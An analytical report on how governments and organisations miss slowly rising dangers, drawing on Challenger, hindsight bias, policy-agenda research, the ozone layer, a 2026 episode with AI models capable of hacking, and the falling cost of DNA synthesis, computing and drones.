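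A company's announcement of whether a model has reached a capability threshold is also a yes-or-no record. The lake experiments suggest that such announcements could get more attention than a rising score, but that people may wrongly conclude that the danger appeared when the answer changed. The lake records could show a gradual shift, though, because the lakes froze in some years and not in others throughout. The company in the first section would have reported "no" ten times in a row and then "yes", so its record would have shown no change until the last report.

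### The Challenger seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. (Kremer's O-ring theory, in the previous section, is named after these rings.) Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and found more after several later flights.

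The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she rejected the common explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. In her account, the engineers investigated the damage each time, found a physical explanation, calculated that the seal would still hold, and formally accepted the risk. After the shuttle flew and returned safely, they no longer treated similar damage as a warning, because it was within their experience. When worse damage appeared, they went through the same process and accepted a little more. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

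The engineers were, in effect, comparing each flight with the last few rather than with the original design, a fixed baseline that allowed no damage to the rings. After gas burned a third of the way through one ring, officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the disaster, replied that the rings were not designed to burn, so the burning showed that something was wrong.

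A safe return was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but that record is compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 12% on each flight. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a similar mistake about floods. People who have experienced only small hazards tend to treat them as the worst that can happen. When dams stop the regular small floods, people build on the flood plain, and the rare large flood then does enough damage to raise the yearly average.

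Vaughan's critics think she lets the managers off too lightly. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers overruled their own engineers. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan used culture to explain what should be explained by power. In his view, the people who understood the danger had not come to see it as normal, but were overruled by people who had a schedule to keep. Perrow's account seems stronger for that night, and Vaughan's for the years before it, when even the worried engineers had mostly gone along with further flights.

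Her story also differs from the other examples because it isn't clear that the danger was rising. The joint had been faulty from the start, and the last launch was far colder than any before it. But people gradually became willing to accept more damage. A company could also miss a danger this way, even with a fixed baseline and good tests, if it raised its threshold each time a model came close to it and nothing bad happened.

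### What could they have known?

After the disaster, the damaged rings look like a clear series of warnings. Part of this clarity is real, because later evidence can make our estimate of an earlier risk more precise than it could have been at the time. When the company in the laboratory example tested its second new version, 16 people in 100 succeeded, and the true rate could reasonably have been anywhere within about seven points of that. After all eleven tests, the company can fit a straight line through the results, which gives the rate for that version to within about three points if the rise really was steady.

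The rest of the clarity is an illusion, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He gave people a short description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34%, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. The estimate for a Gurkha victory was about 21% among people who did not know the result and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won. Both groups who were told a result read the same description, and each thought its own outcome more likely, although at most one was true. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still could not set it aside.

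People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various events were to happen during the trips. Afterwards, if students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. In a doctoral dissertation, Kreis defines hindsight bias as a tendency to recall earlier estimates as more accurate after learning the true values. Kreis argues that the new knowledge changes how people produce the estimate when they try to recall it.

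To separate what people could have known from what only seems obvious now, an investigator can go back to a particular date and use only the evidence that existed then. The investigator needs a rule for judging that evidence which doesn't depend on the outcome, such as a gap of two standard errors from the first version. The same rule should then go to work on similar cases in which nothing went wrong, because a warning sign that appears just as often before safe outcomes is not much of a warning. It also helps if the people who judge the old evidence don't know how the story ended. (Choosing which historical cases to study raises the same difficulty, which a later section takes up.)

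In the laboratory example, the gap from the baseline was only 1.3 standard errors two releases after the first version, so anyone who later says the rise was already obvious by then is overstating what the tests showed. By the fifth release the gap was 2.8 standard errors, and the company could have known about the rise, but it had compared each version with the wrong one.

*Challenger* is a harder case, but the same method helps. Engineers had examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights, and seven of those flights had damage in the kind of joint that failed. The four coldest launches were all among the seven. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about one in 250. It is fair to pick out temperature now because the engineers themselves raised the cold the night before the launch. If nobody had thought of it until after the disaster, the match would mean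 less, since with enough possible causes to choose from, one will usually fit. The discussion that night concentrated on the flights with damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so the link with temperature looked weak. It became clear only when someone added the flights without damage, which made up nearly all of the warmer launches.

So the people in that discussion had good evidence that cold made damage more likely. They had much less evidence about how likely the damage was to destroy the shuttle, because no shuttle had been lost that way and no earlier launch had been nearly as cold.

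## Why do governments tend to wait for a dramatic event?

Governments often don't act on dangers they know about. Ministers and legislators hear about far more problems than they have time for, so most of these problems wait, and a disaster can make one of them a priority.

The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He thought new policy depended on three things that develop largely separately: the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have ready, and the political mood. When the three come together, change becomes possible for a short time, which he called a policy window. According to a course paper by Mowl, Kingdon found that crises mattered more in transport than in health, partly because the effects of transport crises are more concentrated. A plane crash might kill a hundred people in one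 place, while an illness might kill as many in dozens of hospitals over several weeks.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and government attention to a problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often fought over how broad the debate should be. After an oil spill, for example, environmental groups might want to discuss all offshore drilling, while the company would rather discuss only the ship involved.

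Some disasters attract much more attention than others. Birkland tried to explain the differences by news coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many groups spoke up, and their attitudes to existing policy. These factors explained attention to earthquakes better than attention to hurricanes, and he thought this was because earthquakes involve more politics. Attention doesn't guarantee a new policy. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* describes a complex path from event to policy change, which depends partly on whether people learn from the event.

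This research studies what happens after disasters, so it provides good evidence that disasters can lead to action, but it can't show how often governments act without one.

### Small signals and large corrections

Budgets offer a broader test, because governments revise them every year whether or not anything dramatic has happened. An older theory, incrementalism, held that officials start from last year's policy and adjust it a little:

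policy this year = policy last year + a small adjustment

*A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) works out how the sizes of policy adjustments would be distributed if officials weighed all the information they had. Each adjustment would combine many separate indicators, some supporting an increase and others a decrease. Sums of many separate influences tend to follow a bell curve, with most changes moderate and extreme ones very rare.

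American budgets look different. Jones and Baumgartner collected the yearly percentage changes in categories of federal spending from 1947 to 2003, after inflation. Most changes were tiny, fewer were moderate than a bell curve would predict, and a few were enormous. Other researchers found the same shape in British and German national budgets, in Danish local government and in Texas school districts. Kurtosis, a measure of this shape, is 3 for a bell curve. In Baumgartner's figures for American federal spending from 1800 to 1988, it was 40 for domestic spending and 66 for defence.

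Jones and Baumgartner think governments wait because officials follow a few indicators and ignore the rest until something forces them to look. Plenty of information pointed to problems at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant until news outlets published photographs of the abuse.

Baumgartner puts the idea into a simple model. The government's response, R, depends on the strength of the latest signal, S, and on whether the signals so far add up to more than a threshold, C:

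R = λS while the total is below C, and R = βS once it is above C

Here λ is small and β is larger. Suppose a signal of strength 3 arrives every year, C is 13, λ is 0.1 and β is 2. The response is 0.3 in each of the first four years and 6 in the fifth. The fifth signal is no stronger than the first, but the response is twenty times as large. Anyone trying to explain the increase will probably look for something that happened in year five.

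A sudden large response may be only a partial attempt to catch up, even if it looks like an overreaction. In this example, the government's responses over five years add up to 7.2, while responses that matched each signal would have added up to 15.

Governments do sometimes overcorrect, though, and because attention is scarce, correcting their neglect of one risk can lead them to neglect another. Birkland (2009) notes that attention to terrorism was arguably too low before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that such attacks create political pressure to "do something". The United States then reorganised much of its emergency management around terrorism. A study of Hurricane Katrina that Birkland co-wrote, summarised on his Scholars Strategy Network page, found that this shift had weakened the government's ability to handle natural disasters.

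*How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) found that the excess of very large budget changes is highly robust. ("Punctuated equilibrium" means long periods of stability broken by bursts of change.) The cause is less certain, and *Explaining Punctuations* (2013) considers several possibilities. For instance, defence spending may jump when a war breaks out because the danger has increased.

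Institutions also add resistance. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found more friction at the later stages of making policy than at the earlier ones in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. A legislature can hold a hearing on a small worry fairly easily, but a new law or budget needs agreement from many more people. *The Nonlinear Effect of Information on Political Attention* (Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues, 2017) noted that the explanation based on attention still lacked direct support, and tested it by comparing surges of news coverage with hearings in Congress. As the title indicates, attention did not rise in simple proportion to the news.

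### Crises without a beginning

An earthquake has a date, and everyone knows which agency should respond. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes "creeping crises", which have no clear beginning or end. It defines them as threats to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develop over time and in different places. Smaller incidents give warning of them, attention comes and goes, and the authorities do not deal with them adequately.

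One example is organised crime in the Netherlands. Experts had warned for years that Dutch criminals had a major role in the drug trade and were becoming more violent, but politicians did not make the problem a priority. On 18 September 2019 an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a witness against a gang leader, in front of his Amsterdam home. The next day politicians said they were shocked and called for a broad response.

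A slow crisis gives authorities plenty of time to act, but they may not realise that the time matters. Handling an early incident well may even make things worse, because attention then fades while the underlying threat keeps growing. Responsibility is also unclear. Boin and Lodge (2019), in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management*, observe that nearly every public body now has a crisis room and a formal way of managing risks, and they place creeping crises in the gap between the two. AI that makes biology easier could fall into the same gap, since it might concern the departments of health, science, trade and defence, and none would have an obvious moment to take charge.

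The idea of a creeping crisis helps explain why governments neglect slow threats, but it can't show how often they do. The definition includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that a government dealt with in time would not count as a creeping crisis.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar imbalance between events and accumulating harms. An event is easy to picture and describe, and investigators can examine it afterwards, whereas an accumulating harm may leave no single thing to inspect. If someone becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, the assistant may have caused the isolation, the isolation may have led them to use the assistant, or both. Researchers also have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long, and against what baseline.

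Li and colleagues write about everyday use of AI, and they treat an engineered outbreak as one of the vivid catastrophes that already get attention. But while people can easily imagine an outbreak, the weakening over years of the barriers to causing one is as hard to see as the harms that concern Li and colleagues. They argue by analogy with social media and do not measure how much attention each kind of risk receives.

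### Costs that people can see

Even an official who understands a slow danger may have little to gain from preventing it. Suppose a safeguard costs companies money every year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster, from 1% to 0.5%. Over a four-year term, the chance of at least one disaster falls from about 4% to about 2%, so an official who rejects the safeguard still has about a 96% chance of leaving office without a disaster. The companies complain about the safeguard in every term, but it prevents a disaster in only about two terms in a hundred, and nobody can tell which two because the disasters didn't happen.

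Voters seem to reinforce this tendency to wait. In a 2009 study of American elections, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage.

Officials get blamed for neglect, and Boin and colleagues argue that a long build-up to a disaster makes the blame worse, because nobody can credibly say they had no time to act. But the blame comes after the disaster, often when a different government is in power. The disaster also makes doing nothing an obvious mistake, so an official who would have been criticised for an expensive rule a month earlier may now be criticised for not having one.

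### The fire-alarm argument

People may also hold back because they don't want to look foolish. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students answered a questionnaire while the room slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Five of the eight groups made up of three real participants did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

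In Yudkowsky's explanation, nobody wants to seem panicky, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how others are reacting, and sees only calm people. A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky argues that nothing will do the same for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. Sceptics will be able to dispute every impressive result by saying that the task was easier than anyone had thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than many had supposed. The public can't rely on experts to notice in time either. Yudkowsky recalls that Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered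 flight was fifty years away, and that he and his brother achieved it two years later.

Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doubts that fire alarms remove that fear. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a real alarm was ringing. She thinks concern usually spreads gradually, more slowly than it should but without leaving people paralysed. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person agrees, and a third gets up to look.

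Much of Grace's evidence about alarms is anecdotal, including a collection of tweets from people ignoring them. Her claim that few dangers have a natural alarm also fits Yudkowsky's view. They disagree about what happens without one. Yudkowsky thinks more evidence will persuade few people until it is nearly too late, while Grace thinks each new piece of evidence makes it a little easier for the next person to speak up. The smoke experiment can't settle this, because the students had only a few minutes and none of them had the job of looking for danger, while governments have years and can pay people to do it.

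Grace also points out that fire alarms, unlike natural signs of danger, exist because somebody installed them and somebody made a rule that people should leave when they ring. The person who writes such a rule is usually far from any fire and so doesn't look frightened. A government could avoid embarrassment in the same way, by agreeing on a trigger for action before anyone has to admit to being worried.

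### The ozone layer

Grace mentions the ozone layer as a case in which people acted without an alarm. The layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. The dramatic finding came eleven years later, when British scientists reported a "hole" that appeared over Antarctica each spring.

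| Date | What happened | Time from the ozone-hole paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their warning | 11 years before |
| April 1975 | The governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) backs a programme on risks to the ozone layer | 10 years before |
| 1976 | The US National Academy of Sciences supports the hypothesis | 9 years before |
| 1976 or 1977 | Delegates adopt a World Plan of Action for research and monitoring | 8 or 9 years before |
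| March 1985 | Countries agree the Vienna Convention | 2 months before |
| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the paper on the ozone hole | – |
| September 1987 | Countries agree the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs | 28 months after |

(UNEP's own pages disagree about the year of the World Plan of Action.)

Before the ozone hole became public, several countries had already banned some uses of CFCs, apparently prompted by the 1976 report. González and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, also credit consumer boycotts and technical innovation. According to UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40*, countries had never before accepted, even in principle, that they should deal with a global environmental danger before it was proven or had done noticeable harm.

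During the 1970s, estimates of the likely damage to the ozone layer varied widely from year to year, and some people used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the idea that it was at risk. The Vienna Convention later committed countries to protecting the ozone layer only in principle. It set no binding targets, and most of the countries that signed it were slow to ratify it. Countries agreed on binding international limits only after the ozone hole was public.

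Accounts differ on how much the hole contributed to those limits. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says that the hole's discovery "spurred on" the Protocol. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a US Senate committee that most scientists at the time of the talks considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes (Benedick, 2005). At existing levels of emissions, those models predicted no worldwide loss of ozone for at least twenty years. The available measurements showed that less ultraviolet light was reaching the ground, not more.

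A negotiator has some reason to stress how little proof his side needed. But the two accounts are compatible, because the hole could have alarmed the public and put pressure on governments even while scientists were unsure what had caused it. It would then have served more as a focusing event than as evidence. The Protocol probably came sooner because of the hole, though nobody can say how much sooner.

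Earlier work also helped, because the Vienna Convention had already given UNEP the power to start negotiations on a protocol, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* explains. Without that power, governments would have had to spend some of those 28 months agreeing on how to negotiate.

The ozone hole seemed sudden because the world learned of ten years of decline from a single paper. The geophysicist Joseph Farman had recorded a gradual fall in ozone above one Antarctic base between 1975 and 1984 (AFP, 2023).

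Governments paid for ozone research, restricted some products and set up a way to negotiate before any dramatic event. They waited for one before accepting the costliest step. This fits the argument about blame, because limits on a widely used chemical impose visible costs on its makers and users, while research programmes annoy hardly anyone.

### Mythos and Fable

SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a similar case from 2026, involving AI and hacking. Cybersecurity experts had warned for years that AI models were passing the milestones that would make them useful in real attacks. Then Anthropic produced Claude Mythos, which completed a 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts. Its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals moved the issue to the top of the American government's AI agenda.

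Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected companies and government agencies, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. SecureBio thinks this went well, but only because one company chose to act responsibly.

Two months later Anthropic released another model, Fable, to the public. Officials feared that users would get around its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. They raised these concerns informally because no established procedure existed. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using Fable, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions but kept the right to reimpose them, and the public can use Fable again.

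SecureBio says only that the 90-minute deadline was reported. It tells the story to argue for independent testing, and it develops such tests itself, so it has an interest in making the government look unprepared. But the order of events in its account, a weak response to years of warnings and then a very strong one within hours, fits the pattern in the budget data.

The story also doesn't fully fit the idea that governments wait for a disaster. A company's release of a product focused attention on hacking. In SecureBio's account, officials acted on what Fable might let people do, without waiting for a major attack. That is much better than waiting, although a decision made in 90 minutes can easily be too strict or too lax. The government had already called for better testing of AI models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but SecureBio thinks much of that plan's work on testing had still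 to be put into practice.

Mythos worked partly like Yudkowsky's fire alarm. It made concern about AI and hacking respectable in Washington, but it did not produce agreement on what to do next. This supports Grace's point that an alarm is useful mainly when somebody has already decided what people should do when it rings.

SecureBio expects a similar moment in biology, but with a less clear signal. An AI model can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, so a company can show fairly directly what its model can do. Causing biological harm also takes physical work, and SecureBio thinks dangerous ability in biology is likely to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, with no single clear line. There may therefore be no release as convincing as Mythos was, and the first event everyone recognises could then be an attack.

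## Which earlier technologies lost their barriers slowly?

Long before AI, other technologies that could do harm became cheaper and easier to use over many years. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of international security, distinguishes periods of technological change by who controls the technology. In a closed period, governments and their contractors develop the important weapons and keep them secret, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. In an open period, the public can buy new inventions and use them in ways the inventors never intended. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) argues that the late nineteenth century was an open period and that we are living in another.

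Cronin's main example from the nineteenth century is dynamite. Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and people could soon buy it easily, at one time for 36 cents a pound in Oregon. Cronin credits it with starting the first worldwide wave of modern terrorism, which killed or injured thousands of civilians. Nobel tried to control dynamite through patents, but rivals brought out as many as 125 varieties. Governments were reluctant to restrict it even after accidents and attacks, because railway and mining companies wanted it. Cronin tells the story at length in a book that Law, Avant and colleagues (2021) review in *Roundtable XII-14*.

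Governments that had been reluctant to regulate explosives sometimes changed course abruptly. In 1883, after Irish republicans had set off bombs in London, the British Parliament passed a severe law on explosives in a single day. The United States had no permanent federal licensing of explosives until 1970, more than a century after Nobel patented dynamite.

The Kalashnikov rifle started as a closed technology. The Soviet Union adopted it in the late 1940s and withheld it even from North Korea during the Korean War. The barrier fell because the Soviet government chose to lower it. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, used the rifle to improve relations with allies, and factories in China, Egypt, Poland and elsewhere began to make it. According to figures Cronin cites, rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949, and 55% after 1950. She warns that the rifle was not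 the only cause, and the second period also includes the collapse of the European empires.

Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*, observes that analysts asked about terrorists and technology often mention dramatic episodes, such as the Afghan fighters who shot down three Soviet helicopters with four missiles in 1986. Cronin looks instead at cheap, widely available products. She thinks such a product is hard to contain if companies sell it, it has good uses and many people can profit from it. All three conditions apply to made-to-order DNA, fast computers and small drones, but not to Iran's uranium enrichment, which is a closed, state-run programme.

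### Made-to-order DNA

Biologists can order DNA by sending a company the sequence of letters they want. The biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson has tracked the price for years. Companies charged roughly ten dollars a letter in 2000 and less than ten cents by about 2017. The price fell about a hundredfold, halving about every two and a half years. Cost was the main barrier that fell, along with the time and skill laboratories had once needed to make long pieces of DNA themselves. The other barriers to causing harm, including tacit knowledge, did not fall with the price.

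Three scientific papers stand out in that decline, though no single year does. In 2002, American researchers reported that they had built a working virus from made-to-order DNA, and members of Congress introduced a resolution criticising the journal *Science* for publishing the work. In 2005, scientists described their reconstruction of a virus that had caused a historic pandemic. A new federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the work and supported publication. In 2018, a Canadian team published its reconstruction of an extinct animal virus, which revived the argument over publishing such work.

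Much of the argument each time was about whether a journal should have printed the paper. A journal editor can accept or reject a paper on a particular day, but nobody controlled the price of DNA.

There were many warnings about the price of synthetic DNA. In 2004 the Harvard geneticist George Church proposed that companies screen orders for DNA and that governments license the machines that make it. In 2006 the *Guardian* showed how lax the checks were by ordering a short, harmless fragment of a dangerous virus's DNA and having it delivered to a London address.

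Synthesis screening, which means checking orders and the customers who place them, grew slowly and was mostly voluntary. In 2009 five large suppliers agreed on a common way to screen, and in 2010 the American government issued voluntary guidance, which it revised in 2023. In 2024 it announced that federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025 a new administration ordered a replacement for that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. At the end of 2025, 23 years after the first of the three papers, no federal law required every American supplier to screen its orders, though legislators have since proposed such laws.

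Competition between suppliers explains part of the delay. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that a supplier who screens properly spends money and sometimes delays orders, while a careless competitor ships the same day. Falling DNA prices probably made this worse, because more people could buy DNA while each check took up a larger share of the sale. Suppose a biologist needs an hour, at $60, to check a suspicious order for 1,000 letters of DNA. In 2000, at $10 a letter, the order brought in $10,000 and the check cost 0.6% of that. At ten cents a letter, the order brings in $100 and the check costs 60% of it.

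Screening also needs maintenance. In October 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, a study in *Science* reported that some protein sequences redesigned with AI got past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers had not shown that the designs would be dangerous, and suppliers received fixes before the paper appeared. The incident was handled well, but the software had been adequate only for the tools that existed when its makers wrote it.

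So the fall in cost was measured, published and discussed at the time, and governments tolerated it. They had a decent reason, since cheap DNA was very useful for medicine and nobody had used it in an attack. But the absence of attacks is weak evidence of safety, as the shuttle's safe flights were before *Challenger*. Even if the chance of an attack had been 1% every year since 2002, the chance of seeing none by the end of 2025 would have been about 80%.

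### Computers that outgrew their limits

In the early 1990s the United States restricted exports of powerful computers, because other countries could use them to design weapons or break codes. The rules measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) records how the limit changed. The table shows the main steps for sales to countries such as Russia and China.

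| Date | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Over ten years the export licence limit for computers rose 974-fold, doubling about once a year on average. The falling barrier was the need for a rare, specialised machine. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the level that required an export licence in 1992.

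A Stanford University study commissioned by the U.S. Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS was becoming a poor basis for export limits, because computing power was spreading and people were using it in new ways. The government relaxed the limits shortly afterwards, and the number of licences for supercomputer exports fell by almost 90%, according to the chairman of a 1998 U.S. Senate hearing.

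In 1997 Americans learned that nuclear weapons laboratories in Russia and a military research institute in China had obtained American computers without licences. China returned one machine that November. Russia took two years to agree to move 16 IBM computers from a weapons laboratory to a new commercial centre in the same town. Congress responded in 1997 with a law that made exporters announce such sales in advance and gave government departments ten days to object.

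But the new law could not stop ordinary machines from improving, or people from linking them together. *Export Controls* (2000), by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that people had connected freely available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when a single machine above 28,000 needed a licence. Scientists at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore warned that ignoring such clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at another laboratory, Los Alamos, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, so the old barrier had not disappeared completely.

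The government then went from lagging behind the technology to getting ahead of it. The limit for military buyers rose 29-fold between July 1999 and January 2002, far faster than computers improved. To justify the last increase, the White House told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling machines at the new level. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one was. The claim had come from the computer industry, which had also asked for the change. This resembles the pattern in government budgets, where governments neglect a signal for a long time and then make a very large correction.

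The 1997 law also required the president, each time he raised the limit, to tell Congress about the military uses of computers between the old limit and the new one. In January 2002 those were machines between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS, a little over a doubling. The limit had risen nearly a thousandfold since 1992, but the law did not require a report on that total increase. Congress had noticed the problem by 2000, when it required yearly studies of the cumulative effect of exporting sensitive technology, but GAO found that the Defense Department had not completed them.

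The harm done by the higher limits is hard to estimate. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating a nuclear explosion requires secret data from real tests. But an American nuclear security agency concluded in 2001 that computers above 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapons designers. Another official assessment that year warned that better computers could replace live tests and large factories. If they did, the harm would be very hard to detect from outside, because foreign intelligence services look for those tests and factories.

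Officials noticed this erosion and mostly gave in to it. The State Department said that the government could no longer control such computers effectively. It may well have been right, although a 2001 Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. An unenforceable limit does nothing but burden honest exporters. But the government should have studied what the country was losing overall before deciding to give up the limit, and it made that decision seven times without such a study.

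### Small drones

Flying a small unmanned aircraft used to take practice, and often the skill to build one. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling a ready-to-fly drone for $679 that could hold itself steady in the air. When the United States made owners register their drones at the end of 2015, nearly 300,000 did so within a month. The barriers of cost and skill had fallen, and most buyers wanted to take photographs.

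People had worried about terrorists with drones for at least a decade by then. The Russian arms-control specialist Eugene Miasnikov published a report on the threat in 2004. The cover photograph of *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) shows a drone that Pakistani forces found in a suspected al-Qaeda hideout in 2005. In 2011, US authorities charged a Massachusetts man with planning to attack the Pentagon using a remote-controlled plane.

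Rassler's report appeared in October 2016, the same month that the Islamic State first killed people with a drone, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the United States Military Academy. A bomb hidden inside the drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017 the group released a video of nearly a dozen attacks in which modified commercial drones dropped munitions. An American general later said that about 70 drones flew over a 24-hour period in the battle for Mosul, and that the Iraqi advance almost stopped. The campaign peaked that spring, about six months after the first deaths.

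Drones had been getting cheaper and easier to fly all along, but those six months must have felt sudden after more than a decade of warnings about a threat that hardly materialised. Rassler (2025) describes terrorist use of drones as relative stability punctuated by bursts of rapid innovation, which sounds like threshold thinking.

The multiplied-barriers model from earlier could explain why the same $679 drone added much more danger in Mosul than in Massachusetts. The Islamic State already had explosives, fighters and an enemy within range, so the lack of a cheap, reliable aircraft may have been one of the last things holding it back. A lone attacker in a Western city still faced another barrier. Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* argued that the difficulty of getting or making suitable munitions would limit such attacks, and that they would probably cause more panic than damage.

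The authorities had noticed the threat but mostly treated it as a problem for later. Drone registration helped to identify careless hobbyists but was never likely to hinder the Islamic State. In 2017, after the attacks had begun, DJI programmed its drones not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria. That September, some months after the campaign had peaked, Plaw and Santoro (2017) drew attention in *Reaping the Whirlwind* to "growing evidence" that armed groups were using drones against states. In October 2018, Congress gave American law enforcement agencies wider powers to bring down threatening drones.

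Barriers to drone use have kept falling. In *On the Horizon*, a 2025 Combating Terrorism Center article, Rassler argues that changes made during the war in Ukraine are making it easier for armed groups to use drones at longer range, at higher speed and in larger numbers.

### Iran's breakout time

Governments paid only partial attention as the other three barriers fell. By contrast, inspectors measured Iran's uranium enrichment, and officials around the world read the results.

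Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, from the low levels used in power stations to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The deal lengthened it to at least a year by limiting Iran's equipment and its stock of uranium.

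The United States left the deal in May 2018, and from July 2019 inspectors confirmed that Iran was exceeding the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that an American official put breakout time at as little as one week in March 2022, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025. The estimate had fallen from a year to about a week, a factor of about 50.

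In between, the published estimates fluctuated. In June 2022, Albright and Burkhard wrote in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* that Iran had crossed "a new, dangerous threshold". They put the breakout time at zero because Iran could already make a nuclear explosive from its 60% enriched uranium, although enriching it to weapons grade would take a few more weeks. Eight months later, a senior Pentagon official told Congress that breakout would take about 12 days, as the International Business Times reported in *Iran Can Make Material For One Nuclear Bomb In Just 12 Days*. Iran's capability had not declined in the meantime. Estimates vary with assumptions about equipment and often describe the worst case, as the Arms Control Association explains in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*.

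Breakout time also measures only one barrier. A country needs a working device as well as the uranium, and Iran could have worked on both at once. In that case,

time to a bomb = the longer of (time to make the material, time to make the device)

American intelligence agencies estimated in both 2015 and 2022 that building the device would take Iran about a year. So the official estimate of the total time to a bomb hardly changed, even though the time needed for the material fell from a year to a week. In 2023 America's top general spoke of "several months", without explaining his assumptions.

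Iran's opponents lost warning time. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the issue in the Obama White House, wrote that a one-year breakout time was meant to leave time for an international response. If that response takes three months to organise, a fall in breakout time from twelve months to six reduces the margin, but the plan still works. After a fall from four months to two, the plan fails because the material would be ready before the response. A further fall from two weeks to one makes little difference. Breakout time can shrink gradually, but the plan stops working at a definite point, which is set by how quickly other countries can act rather than by anything about uranium. Any safeguard with a long lead time has a similar threshold.

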